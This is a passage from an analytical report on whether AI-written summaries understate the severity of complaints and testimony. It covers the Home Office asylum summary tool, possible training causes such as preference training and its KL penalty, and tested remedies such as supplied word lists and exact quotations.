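None of these figures shows how many summaries understated persecution. According to a Home Office reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

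Under these rules, "problems with the military" would probably score well on consistency, because the woman did have problems with the military. One specialist could still fail the summary as useless for orientation, while another might find it adequate because it identifies the kind of claim and the people involved. So some of the 45 failures may have been unrelated to severity, and some of the 139 passes may have described torture only as a problem.

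Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' conclusion that the failure rate in specialists' later checks was significantly higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot. The two figures aren't directly comparable, although the later rate may have been higher. The pilot removed summaries with missing information, whereas the later checks had no automatic penalty for omissions. If the specialists had used the pilot's standard, even more summaries might have failed. The article also notes that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear.

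The sample was also small. If it was random, 45 failures out of 203 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 17 to 28 per cent. The campaigners estimate that the sample covered 0.3 per cent of the cases processed between April and July 2026. That figure relies on an estimate of about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

### Does the transcript protect the claimant?

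Softening would matter much less if caseworkers always read the full interview. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The summary is only meant to be an aid, and the Home Office regularly checks whether caseworkers have considered all the documents.

Illingworth argues that the tool can save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because people can read a long document faster if they already know what it is about, and caseworkers in the pilot described using the summaries to refresh their memory. But they may also have skimmed more. The evaluation relied on caseworkers to report their own times and didn't measure how thoroughly they read.

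In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, summaries had more influence on people who saw them first. A caseworker who reads a summary and then the whole transcript may therefore still start with the wrong expectation. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people don't always notice such an influence, and the pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all groups of claimants.

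Claimants can't do much to check the summaries either, because they never see them and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it has used AI. They may correct the record of their interview. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law. But that chance might not help claimants when a summary is accurate but far too mild.

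Johari (2026) makes the broader legal argument that the duty not to return people to persecution already imposes procedural requirements on any authority that uses AI to construct the factual record. Johari contends that a generative model rewrites testimony rather than simply retrieving it, compressing complex, culturally specific accounts into "schematic prose". This describes the risk well, but Johari argues from how such models work and doesn't measure what the Home Office's tool did to anyone's account.

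Further details of the pilot may not become public soon. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the ministry's refusal to release information about the evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The decision relied on exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information provided in confidence. To find out whether the tool understates persecution, an outside researcher would need at least some transcripts with their summaries, and many claimants would have good reasons not to want a stranger reading theirs.

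### When somebody stands accused

The life-story study, the care study and the Home Office's checks didn't cover formal grievances, in which a person accuses an employer, a business or a hospital and expects a response. The Singapore study of patient complaints didn't evaluate its one-sentence summaries.

As with the browsers' news summaries, the risk of omission is probably greatest when the serious complaint is a small part of a long text. Examples include a twenty-page grievance that covers four years of rotas, missed promotions and a single assault, and human rights testimony in which a witness describes a whole village before describing the killings.

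Gemma used softer wording for women. If a model described the same injury less seriously for one group of employees, an employer could treat their grievances as less urgent without any manager intending it. Rickman's results are a reason to test for this, but they don't establish that it happens. Llama 3 had no such bias, all four models tested are now old, and a social worker's description of someone's needs is quite different from an employee's account of an assault.

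Grievances also raise the issue of fairness to the accused, which life stories mostly don't. An employer who circulates a summary stating that a supervisor grabbed an employee may seem to have reached a verdict before hearing from the supervisor. There can also be good reasons to withhold names, especially if the summary will reach people outside the investigation. A cautious human resources officer might therefore prefer "concerns about conduct" to anything more specific.

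But a summary can be fair to the supervisor without hiding what the employee said. "An employee alleges that her supervisor grabbed her arm and threatened to cut her shifts if she reported it" is clearly an allegation and names no one, but it keeps the act, the threat and their working relationship. This wording may even be better for a supervisor who did nothing wrong, because he can respond to it by showing that he wasn't there, but he can't answer "concerns about conduct".

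## Why do models write more neutrally than their sources?

Nobody has established the cause, and there may be several acting together. Shortening a text, the wording of the request, the tastes of the people who rate summaries, safety training and the mathematics of preference training could all make a summary milder than its source. The cause matters in practice because a health board can change its instructions to a model but usually can't retrain it. One group of researchers attributes most of the effect to a penalty used in preference training, but their own numbers contradict that explanation.

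### Shortening favours the majority

A summary of many comments has room mainly for what many people said, so one person's fury is easily lost. Lack of space could therefore explain much of the omission, but it would shift summaries towards the majority's tone, which may not be neutral. If nine in ten letters about a clinic were furious, a summary shaped only by lack of space would sound furious too. TripAdvisor's summaries were more positive than the reviews, as this explanation predicts for hotels that most guests liked.

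Shortening a single text could also weaken it, because words such as "absolute" and "appalling" are easy to cut. But models change a text's tone even when nobody asks them to shorten it. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) examined emails that people had written in a game, some of them curt, dismissive or annoyed. Language models made these emails more formal and more empathetic when rewriting them. In the browser audit, Edge toned down far more of the same angry articles than Comet did, which also suggests that shortening isn't the whole explanation.

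### Requests and conventions

People usually write minutes, abstracts and briefing papers in a calm style. A model trained on such documents may imitate their style when asked for a summary. Some products may also add hidden instructions to be neutral.

Weak evidence suggests that the type of document matters. *Prompt Sentiment* (Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025) tested five models on 500 prompts in positive, neutral and negative versions. In legal, financial and technical writing, the models used a formal, neutral tone whatever the tone of the prompt. In stories and blog posts, they matched the prompt's emotion and sometimes exaggerated it, and in health care they often amplified negative feeling. The models are now very old, and the prompts were requests for new text rather than summaries.

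*DSIPA* (2026) offers indirect evidence that models tend to write neutrally. It describes a method for detecting AI-written text in which a model rewrites a text in a low-emotion style and the change in sentiment is measured. Human writing changed more than AI writing, perhaps because the AI writing was already close to the requested style.

However, models don't always write neutrally. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used a list of emotional words to compare drafts of argumentative essays with their revisions. Human revisions typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5 per cent. Revisions by language models increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent and negative language by 24 to 38 per cent. If models add emotion to essays and remove it from news articles, how neutrally they write must depend partly on the task.

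### What raters like, and what safety training might remove

Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, so a model could learn to write neutrally from raters who prefer balanced prose. People who rate summaries of public opinion are sometimes asked to count neutrality as a strength, as they were for DeliberationBank.

The evidence on raters' tastes is mixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive answers, and it offers preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. This counts against the idea that raters reward caution, and it may help explain why summaries so often make scientific claims more definite. But a sentence can be assertive and still mild, as in "The closure raises concerns about access", which contains no hedge.

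Raters may prefer familiar wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that traces the narrowing of models' writing partly to this preference, known as typicality bias. "Raised concerns" is a familiar phrase, so the bias could favour it over a bereaved man's own words. The paper's own experiments found that training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed which writing it preferred when used as a judge. A model that writes blandly may therefore still rate a less bland summary as better.

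Safety training, which discourages models from producing harmful material, could make them avoid graphic details. Subbiah and colleagues suspected this had happened in the life-story summaries. If safety training were the main cause, summaries would lose graphic accounts much more often than equally serious accounts in plain language. But the browsers removed anger from news articles on every topic, which doesn't fit that pattern very well.

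### How preference training works

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

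A model that pursues reward alone may find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

J = average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ reference model)

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also used to calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β should keep the trained model closer to the reference.

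GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a known formula for the model that would maximise this quantity exactly:

probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model writes a vivid summary of a letter half the time and a neutral one the other half. The reward model scores the neutral summary 1.0 and the vivid one 0.8. The formula then gives these results.

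| β | Vivid summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 27 |
| 1.00 | 45 |
| Reference model | 50 |

A small difference in reward nearly eliminates the vivid summaries when the penalty is weak. A stronger penalty brings them back.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its formula also contains a reference model and a β, which has much the same role.

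### Do low-risk words earn more reward?

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026), Krasitskii and colleagues propose that neutral words are a safe choice when raters disagree. Suppose raters score summaries from 1 to 5. Half give a vivid summary 5 and half give it 2, while all of them give a neutral summary 4. The neutral summary has a higher average, 4 compared with 3.5, even though half the raters prefer the vivid one.

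This could well happen, but disagreement among raters isn't enough to cause it. Training maximises the average reward, regardless of how much the rewards vary. If the critics gave the vivid summary 3 instead of 2, both summaries would average 4 and training would favour neither. The proposal therefore works only if some raters dislike vivid wording more strongly than others enjoy it, which the study didn't measure.

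### The penalty has the wrong effect

Krasitskii and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They report that sentiment variance, the spread of the summaries' tone scores, fell by 30 to 40 per cent after reinforcement learning and by 25 to 30 per cent after DPO. They attribute about 82 per cent of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. The table shows their variances, with the falls calculated from the reference model's 0.210.

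| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Fall from reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (reference) | – | 0.210 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33 |

The falls in variance cover a wider range than the paper's summary suggests. More importantly, the reported variance moves further from the reference model's 0.210 each time β rises, for both training methods, even though a stronger penalty should bring it closer.

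One proposed explanation is that the penalty suppresses rare words, which often carry emotion. But the penalty depends on how much the trained model differs from the reference model, not on how rare a word is. If both models use "appalling" in one summary in a thousand, the word adds nothing to the penalty. If every summary earned the same reward, the penalty would leave the trained model unchanged.

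If the reward favours emotional words, the penalty can limit how much their use increases, but the trained model should still write more emotionally than the reference. All six trained models in the table wrote less emotionally.

When a model can choose among many kinds of summary, a slight influence from the reward might make its summaries neutral, and a stronger influence might make them vivid again. The three variances for reinforcement learning could then be correct. But the reward would still have caused the move away from 0.210, and the variance would have to start rising again at some higher β.

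### Has anyone else seen this?

Real training doesn't always behave as the formula predicts. One earlier study found an effect in the same unexpected direction, though on a different measure. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, with β set at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. They then measured how much 16 summaries of the same post differed from one another. They expected a stronger penalty (a higher β) to preserve more variety, but it reduced variety and generally made the summaries worse.

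Other experiments found that a stronger penalty preserves more variety, as expected. In *SuperHF* (2023), a model trained without a penalty ended up giving very similar answers, while one trained with a strong penalty kept almost as much variety as it had at the start. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a narrower range of answers, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure.

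None of these experiments measured emotion. A model could write 16 differently worded summaries of a letter that are all bland, or 16 nearly identical ones that all report the death.

### What the 82 per cent measures

Krasitskii and colleagues estimated how each part of the training objective raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. The share of each part's own influence that lowered the probability was 82 per cent for the penalty, 75 per cent for a rule that limits the size of each training step, and 58 per cent for the reward.

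These figures don't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty, because they leave out how strong each part's influence was. Suppose the penalty had 10 units of influence and the reward had 100. The penalty would account for 8.2 units of suppression and the reward for 58, so the penalty's share would be about 12 per cent, ignoring the third part.

*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, an earlier paper by the same team (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), gives a different figure. It used the same two models and the same two sources of text, and attributed 62 per cent of the suppression to the penalty and 28 per cent to the reward. However, it treats negative scores as suppression, and its scores for the reward are positive. It also defines sentiment variance as the spread within a text, whereas the August paper uses the spread across the whole collection,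 yet both report a variance of 0.210 before reinforcement learning and 0.121 after it.

The August paper's text conflicts with its tables over languages as well as over extractive and abstractive summaries. According to the text, summaries lose the most emotion in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. But in the table, English has the lowest variance of the eight languages, at 0.121, compared with 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian. The earlier paper's figures fit the claim, with a fall from source to summary of 25 per cent in English and about 37 per cent in Hungarian, though machine translation of the texts may have contributed.

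The team's small human test supports the basic finding without relying on variance. Three raters scored the summaries, with lower scores meaning more neutral. Summaries from the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the reference model. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the summaries became more neutral after this training, but the size and cause of the change remain unknown.

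### The change may begin earlier

The study used the model after supervised fine-tuning as its baseline, so it excluded any effect that fine-tuning had already had on tone. Two experiments with OLMo, a family of models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training, suggest that this could be important.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety across 15 tasks, three of them summarisation. In OLMo models trained to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4 points and reinforcement learning restored 4. In models trained to answer directly, the losses at the same three stages were 38, 23 and 5 points. Reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the loss at that stage. Most of the loss came from supervised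 fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples and uses neither a reward nor a penalty.

The content of the fine-tuning examples seems to matter. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step models lost so much variety so early because they learned from the answers of only two other models, while the direct models learned from a wider mix of sources. The study didn't measure tone, but if the summaries used for fine-tuning are mostly calm, a model could likewise learn to write calmly before anyone asks raters for their preferences.

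The closest test of tone, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used fiction. It had four versions of OLMo 32B continue short stories that were cut off partway through. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, as percentages of sentences.

| Author of the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
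|---|---|---|---|
| Original writer | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Base model | 47 | 33 | 13 |
| Fully trained model | 7.5 | 13 | 45 |

The base model's writing was far more dramatic than the original writers', and the fully trained model's was far less dramatic than theirs. Sadness and warmth changed relatively little after supervised fine-tuning. The browsers also tended to reduce some emotions more than others, with anger reduced more than fear, although writing a story and summarizing news are very different tasks.

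Training also lowered the drama in three other model families, though not always as far. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41 per cent of the human continuations. Training reduced this share from 67.6 to 38.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, close to the human level. The share after training was 35.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 32.8 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Training may therefore correct an excess of drama in some models but reduce it well below the human level in others.

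Part of the difference between the base and trained models could come from their prompts. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the trained versions also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues list raters' preferences, the prose used in fine-tuning and the reward as possible causes, but they couldn't separate their effects.

Training does not always make a model calmer than its base version. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and trained versions of Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, and found that later training amplified expressions of distress in Gemma.

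### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each candidate cause makes a prediction that researchers could test on complaints whose severity people had already scored.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | Ask one model for summaries of several lengths and a full-length paraphrase | Only the shorter versions are milder |
| Instructions | At equal length, ask for a neutral summary, a summary, and one that keeps the writer's tone | The third request restores most of the loss |
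| Raters' tastes | Show people pairs of summaries that differ only in force | They choose the milder one |
| Safety training | Compare models before and after it on graphic and plain accounts of equally serious harm | The graphic accounts lose more |
| Reward | Have the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from the reference model | Its choices are milder than average |
| Penalty | Train with several values of β and the same reward for every answer | Summaries still become milder as β rises |

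Parts of these experiments have been done. Kirk and colleagues used best-of-16 selection to study variety, keeping the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 16 for each post. The selected summaries varied between posts about as much as, or more than, ordinary summaries from the reference model. Summaries written after reinforcement learning varied less, so the reward model's scoring couldn't fully explain the loss of variety between posts. Measuring the severity or tone of the selected summaries would require little extra work.

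Researchers could adapt the prompts in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) to test the effect of instructions. These prompts ask for a three-sentence summary and vary only whether the model should emphasise positive outcomes or criticisms and concerns. Researchers would need to replace those options with instructions to write neutrally or preserve the source's tone, because a request to emphasise criticism could make the summary harsher than its source. They would also need to count words, because three-sentence summaries can differ in length.

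Comparing a base model with its trained version is harder, because a base model may not respond to a request for a summary. *Gemma Needs Help* dealt with a similar problem by giving both versions the same opening words of an answer and scoring only what they wrote next. For the clinic letters, both models could start from "The tenth respondent wrote that", and people could check whether each continuation mentions the death.

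## Can prompts or a different procedure keep severity in the summary?

Prompts or a different procedure can probably keep some of the severity in a summary, but nobody has tested these methods on severity itself. The best evidence is for giving a model a list of strongly worded phrases to keep, which brought news summaries somewhat closer in force to the original articles. Methods that balance or merge opinions before summarising can be fairer to large groups, but some would remove a single grave complaint by design.

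Asking models for better summaries has not worked well. Telling them to give every speaker equal attention didn't fix the summaries of parliamentary debates, and asking them to avoid inaccuracies made the scientific claims in their summaries broader.

### Listing the words to keep

In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) tried to preserve moral framing in summaries, meaning words that present something as right or wrong. In their example, campaigners condemn an American climate plan in strong terms, and a neutral summary might weaken this by reporting only that they "criticized" it.

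The researchers used 60 news articles in which people had already marked the morally charged words. Three models summarised each article in up to 200 words, using five prompts. The table shows people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of the summaries by Llama-3-70B, the best of the three models. For each prompt, the last column gives the share of experts' comments that were complaints about moral framing the article didn't contain.

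| Prompt | Crowd | Experts | Added framing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6 |
| Preserve the author's moral framing | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3 |
| First list the morally framed words, then keep as many as possible | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4 |
| Keep as many as possible of these words (chosen by a trained classifier) | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4 |
| Keep as many as possible of these words (marked by people) | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7 |

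The 62 people in the crowd highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well the summaries preserved each one. They gave significantly higher ratings when the prompt supplied a list. Having the model make its own list was no better than a plain request. Eight media researchers, who rated summaries of 24 articles, preferred all four alternatives to the plain request, but the sample was too small to rank those four.

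The models' own lists were a poor match for the words people had marked. They scored 22 to 24 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and the classifier scored 47. The summaries with supplied lists were also about 14 per cent longer than the plain ones, which gave them more room, although longer summaries didn't generally get higher ratings.

The added framing is a serious drawback. One expert complained that a summary described a revelation as "a blow for the Trump campaign" when the article had not. In a consultation, a summary might similarly describe the tenth clinic letter as an attack on a "callous" board, though its author never used that word. The board could then dismiss the letter as abuse and blame the author for the model's wording.

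Moral framing is also different from severity. A list of morally charged words could preserve the furious complaint about parking but do little for the calm letter about the mother's death. A health board would need a list of words that describe harm, such as "died" and "fifty minutes", which nobody has tested.

Emotion labels have a similar limit. In *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026) label each remark in a conversation with one of seven emotions. Small Llama models then summarise the conversation by topic and by speaker, and combine the results. Summarising each speaker separately might stop one person's grievance from being left out of a general topic summary. But the label "anger" covers both mild irritation and fury, and a calm account of a death might be labelled "neutral".

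### Counting opinions first

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) borrow the idea from psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about a probability. Their prompt tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They tested it with five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In two-thirds of the sets, one side outnumbered the other by three to one.

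The results depended on the model. One measure is how far the mix of opinions in the summaries departs from the mix in the sources, so a lower score is fairer. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, counting lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the product reviews from 30.2 to 25.9 but raised the score of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 25.5 to 30.0. (According to the caption of the results table, a plus sign marks an improvement, but the paper's conclusions make sense only if it marks a higher, less fair score.) In an example from the paper, the small model wrote the summary without counting first.

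On another measure, about 65 to 67 per cent of the tweet summaries were unfair, whatever the model or prompt. One side was outnumbered in two-thirds of the sets, so the summaries may have been unfair for almost all of those sets.

The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the true numbers. An organisation can do this by counting opinions separately, having people check the count, and giving the model the totals. For the clinic letters, the summary would then say "seven of the ten". But the totals would not preserve the severity of the tenth letter, which would be counted as just one of three objections.

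### Choosing what the model reads

If there are too many opinions for a model to handle well, a program can select a few that represent the rest. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) label every opinion by sentiment, topic and emotion, then select a small sample with roughly the same proportions of each label as the full collection. GPT-5 then summarises the sample.

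Summaries of 20 chosen opinions about a product, hotel or election candidate had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to a summary of the full collection, compared with 0.77 for random samples. Including emotion when choosing the opinions raised this slightly, to 0.87. The samples used about 97.5 per cent less input text than the full collection.

The standard of comparison is GPT-5's own summary of everything, so a sample that left out a death would lose no marks if that summary had left it out too.

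The selection rule itself can also exclude rare complaints. In the simplest version, the number of places for each label is

places = sample size × share of the collection, rounded to a whole number

Suppose 200 of 10,000 letters are mainly about deaths. Their share is 2 per cent, so in a sample of 20 they get 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 places, which rounds to zero. The program then rejects all of them. It does the same to any topic with less than 2.5 per cent of the letters, however serious the topic is. A second version has the same restriction. The third does not, but it also aims to match the overall proportions. A letter about a death could still enter the sample if the program labelled it as a more common topic, such as transport.

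A simple remedy would be to put all the most serious letters in the sample first, then fill the remaining places in proportion. Marozzo and Iannicelli plan a version in which analysts can prioritise safety issues or minority views, but they haven't tested it.

### Belief merging is a majority vote

The method that Aghaebe and colleagues propose for film reviews is meant to stop models from smoothing over disagreement. It has four steps:

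1. A language model reads each review and records a verdict of 1 (positive) or 0 (negative) on up to seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing.
2. A program considers all 128 possible sets of seven verdicts and picks the one that disagrees least with the critics as a group.
3. A language model turns each of the seven winning verdicts into a sentence.
4. It combines the sentences into a summary.

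The paper describes the second step as a compromise, "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting". The appendix shows that it is a majority vote. For a possible set of verdicts w, the program adds up every disagreement with every critic c on every aspect j:

total disagreement = Σ over critics Σ over aspects |wⱼ − cⱼ|

Suppose 60 critics like a film's script and 34 dislike it. A positive verdict adds 34 to the total and a negative one adds 60, so the program chooses positive. Each of the seven aspects adds to the total separately, so the verdicts on plot or pacing can't change this, and the majority wins on every aspect. If critics give scores between 0 and 1 instead, the verdict is positive whenever the average is above a half.

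Belief merging can differ from a majority vote when it includes constraints, such as a rule that a film with a bad plot and a bad script can't be a success. The paper's general formula allows constraints, but the appendix doesn't apply any, so its result is a majority vote. Only an exact tie produces a value between 0 and 1, and the printed prompt for the third step explains only the values 0 and 1. The 34 critics who disliked the script therefore have no effect on what the model writes.

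Belief merging did surprisingly well in tests of how clearly summaries expressed disagreement, which GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 10. The small Llama 3B scored 1.2 when given all the reviews at once and 6.4 with belief merging. This is partly because the small Llama models sometimes failed to summarize the reviews at all when given them together. For one film, they produced programming instructions instead. GPT-5 could handle the reviews, and its score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 with belief merging.

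The judge may also have mistaken a contrast between aspects for disagreement among critics. After merging, Llama 3B wrote that the same film had strong performances but a shallow plot, which doesn't show that critics disagreed about either. The researchers also inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and thought that merging suppressed fewer minority views, but better coverage of the seven aspects could have given them that impression.

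Severity is lost even earlier, in the first step, which labels both "dull" and "dangerous" as negative. The model that writes the summary isn't given the reviews, so no prompt at that stage could recover the difference.

The tenth clinic letter shows both faults. The program ignores missing verdicts, so if only the bereaved brother mentions safety, his negative verdict decides the result and the summary would read something like "The plan raises safety concerns". If two supporters add that the closure seems perfectly safe, the vote is two to one and the summary would describe the plan as safe.

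To keep severity, the first step would have to record a severity score and the writer's words, and the second would have to keep the worst harm reported under each aspect instead of the most common verdict. The scale for hospital complaints already applies a similar rule to single letters, but nobody seems to have tried it in a summary of many letters.

### Quotations

A direct quotation preserves severity, intensity and certainty if it is accurate and complete enough. In the Canadian audit, extracts from responses also covered other people's views better than an official summary of the same length did.

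Models don't always quote accurately. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* describes a 2025 check of 21 quotations that a model had extracted from interviews. All 21 appeared word for word in the originals. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study that implied a model's quotations were all fabricated. With only 21 quotations checked, the true error rate could still be up to about 13 per cent. An ordinary program can search the source for each quotation and reject any that doesn't match exactly.

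A search of this kind wouldn't catch a misleading fragment. When Liscio and colleagues had the model list charged words, its summaries contained an average of 4.0 quotations, compared with 1.2 for a plain request and 4.3 in the articles. But some were single words cut from a longer statement. One summary put "regrettable" and "negative" in separate quotation marks, although they came from the same sentence by a protester. Quoting a whole sentence of a complaint is safer, because a reader may take the quotation marks in *the closure will "kill people"* as a sign of doubt.

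Someone also has to choose which sentences to quote, because a model that selects typical or vivid remarks may omit the most severe one.

### Links to the sources

Links let readers check a sentence against the comments behind it, but readers in one project rarely used them. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes work with an American school district that was redrawing its school zones. Models combined residents' accounts into short first-person stories with links to the original comments. Over four months, people opened a link in about 12 per cent of sessions.

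The links were also unreliable. When the researchers checked 20 of the stories, they rated the citations correct only 55 per cent of the time. People then reviewed all 190 model-written stories, dropping 66 and editing 44. The two researchers who knew the comments best also added themes that were conspicuously missing. Checking the links could not have revealed these omissions, because an omitted objection has no sentence to link from.

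Readers may also wonder why a tool chose particular sources. *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions about responses to EU consultations. All 11 people interviewed about it questioned how it selected the sources it displayed.

Readers can see the original wording without clicking a link if the page shows it beside the summary. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that finds ten comments from city council meetings on a chosen issue. It shows excerpts from six of them above an AI summary, and each statement in the summary links to a transcript and video. Among 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28 per cent before they used the tool to 46 per cent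 afterwards.

The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether users understood how serious the comments were. The program also picks the one to three sentences most relevant to the user's search, so a search for "parking" could return a sentence about parking from a speech that went on to describe a death. An official summary could use the same layout but choose the sentence that describes the worst harm.

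### A separate section for serious objections

One response to the problems with the other methods is to give severe or rare objections their own section, so they don't compete with common ones for space. No study cited here has tested this.

A model would first score every response for severity, and people would read those above a fairly low threshold. The threshold should be low because a false alarm takes a few minutes to read, while missing a real one could leave a death unnoticed. If the model flagged 500 of 10,000 responses, reading them at two minutes each would take about 17 hours.

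Staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses, especially because older models scored severity badly in the Singapore study. If they read 300 and find nothing grave, the rate of grave responses among all the unflagged ones is probably below 1 per cent. With 9,500 unflagged responses, that could still mean up to 95 missed cases.

The section should attribute each accusation to its author and come near the beginning of the summary, because officials may never open an appendix.

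### Asking the people who wrote in

Researchers who interview people sometimes show them the findings and ask for corrections, a practice called member checking. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve interviewees agreed to read a 15-page report and discuss it. The researchers asked them whether any interpretation seemed inaccurate or overstated and whether any experiences were missing. Their answers didn't require changes to the interpretations.

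Those questions cover invention, exaggeration and omission, but not understatement directly. A health board should ask its respondents whether the summary makes their experience sound less serious than it was.

Another check is to have participants vote on what the model writes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders vote on collective statements written by a model. Voting suits a search for agreement, but it wouldn't protect a lone witness's account, because other people can't confirm from their own experience that his brother died waiting.

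An open invitation to complain may not achieve much either. The website in the school district asked visitors to share what the stories had missed and got one response. It would probably work better to send each person who wrote one of the gravest letters the sentence about their own case. This is also much less work than consulting everyone, but it can't help someone whose letter the model failed to flag.

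### The clinic letters again

The best-supported method is to supply a list of words to keep, although using it for harm instead of moral judgement is an untested change. For the clinic letters, a member of staff could count the opinions and mark "died", "waiting for an ambulance" and "kill people" in the tenth letter. The prompt would give the model the counts and the marked words, ask it to quote whole sentences, and forbid any judgement that the letters don't contain. A summary that followed these instructions could read:

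> Seven of the ten respondents supported the closure and two objected to longer journeys. One wrote, "My brother died in March waiting for an ambulance. Close this clinic and you will kill people."

This version is only four words longer than one that paraphrases the tenth letter, and it keeps the writer's anger and certainty as well as the death. A program could confirm that the quotation is exact. The board could then show it to the brother before publication, in case he wants to leave out the month so his neighbours don't recognise him.

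## Can a model be trained to preserve severity?

No study cited here has trained a model to preserve severity. Training has made summaries match the balance of opinion in their sources more closely, cover more of the sources' points and sound less neutral, but some of the existing rewards could make a model soften a serious complaint.

### Rewarding the right balance of praise and blame

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, noticed that several older systems exaggerated the majority's view. When most reviews of a product were positive, the summaries were more positive still, while people's own summaries stayed closer to the reviews. The researchers tried to correct this in flan-T5-large, a small model that is now very old. It first learned to imitate human-written summaries of Amazon products. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching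 the polarity of the reviews, meaning their balance of positive and negative:

polarity reward = −|polarity of summary − polarity of reviews|

A classifier gives each sentence a probability of being positive, from 0 to 1, and a text's polarity is the average of these probabilities. Two more rewards encouraged the model to keep the reviews' content and to write grammatically. The table shows results for 200 products. A smaller gap means a closer match in polarity, and a higher ROUGE-1 score means more words in common with a human-written summary.

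| Summaries | Average polarity gap | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.178 | 29.2 |
| Polarity reward only | 0.125 | 25.2 |
| All three rewards | 0.153 | 28.4 |
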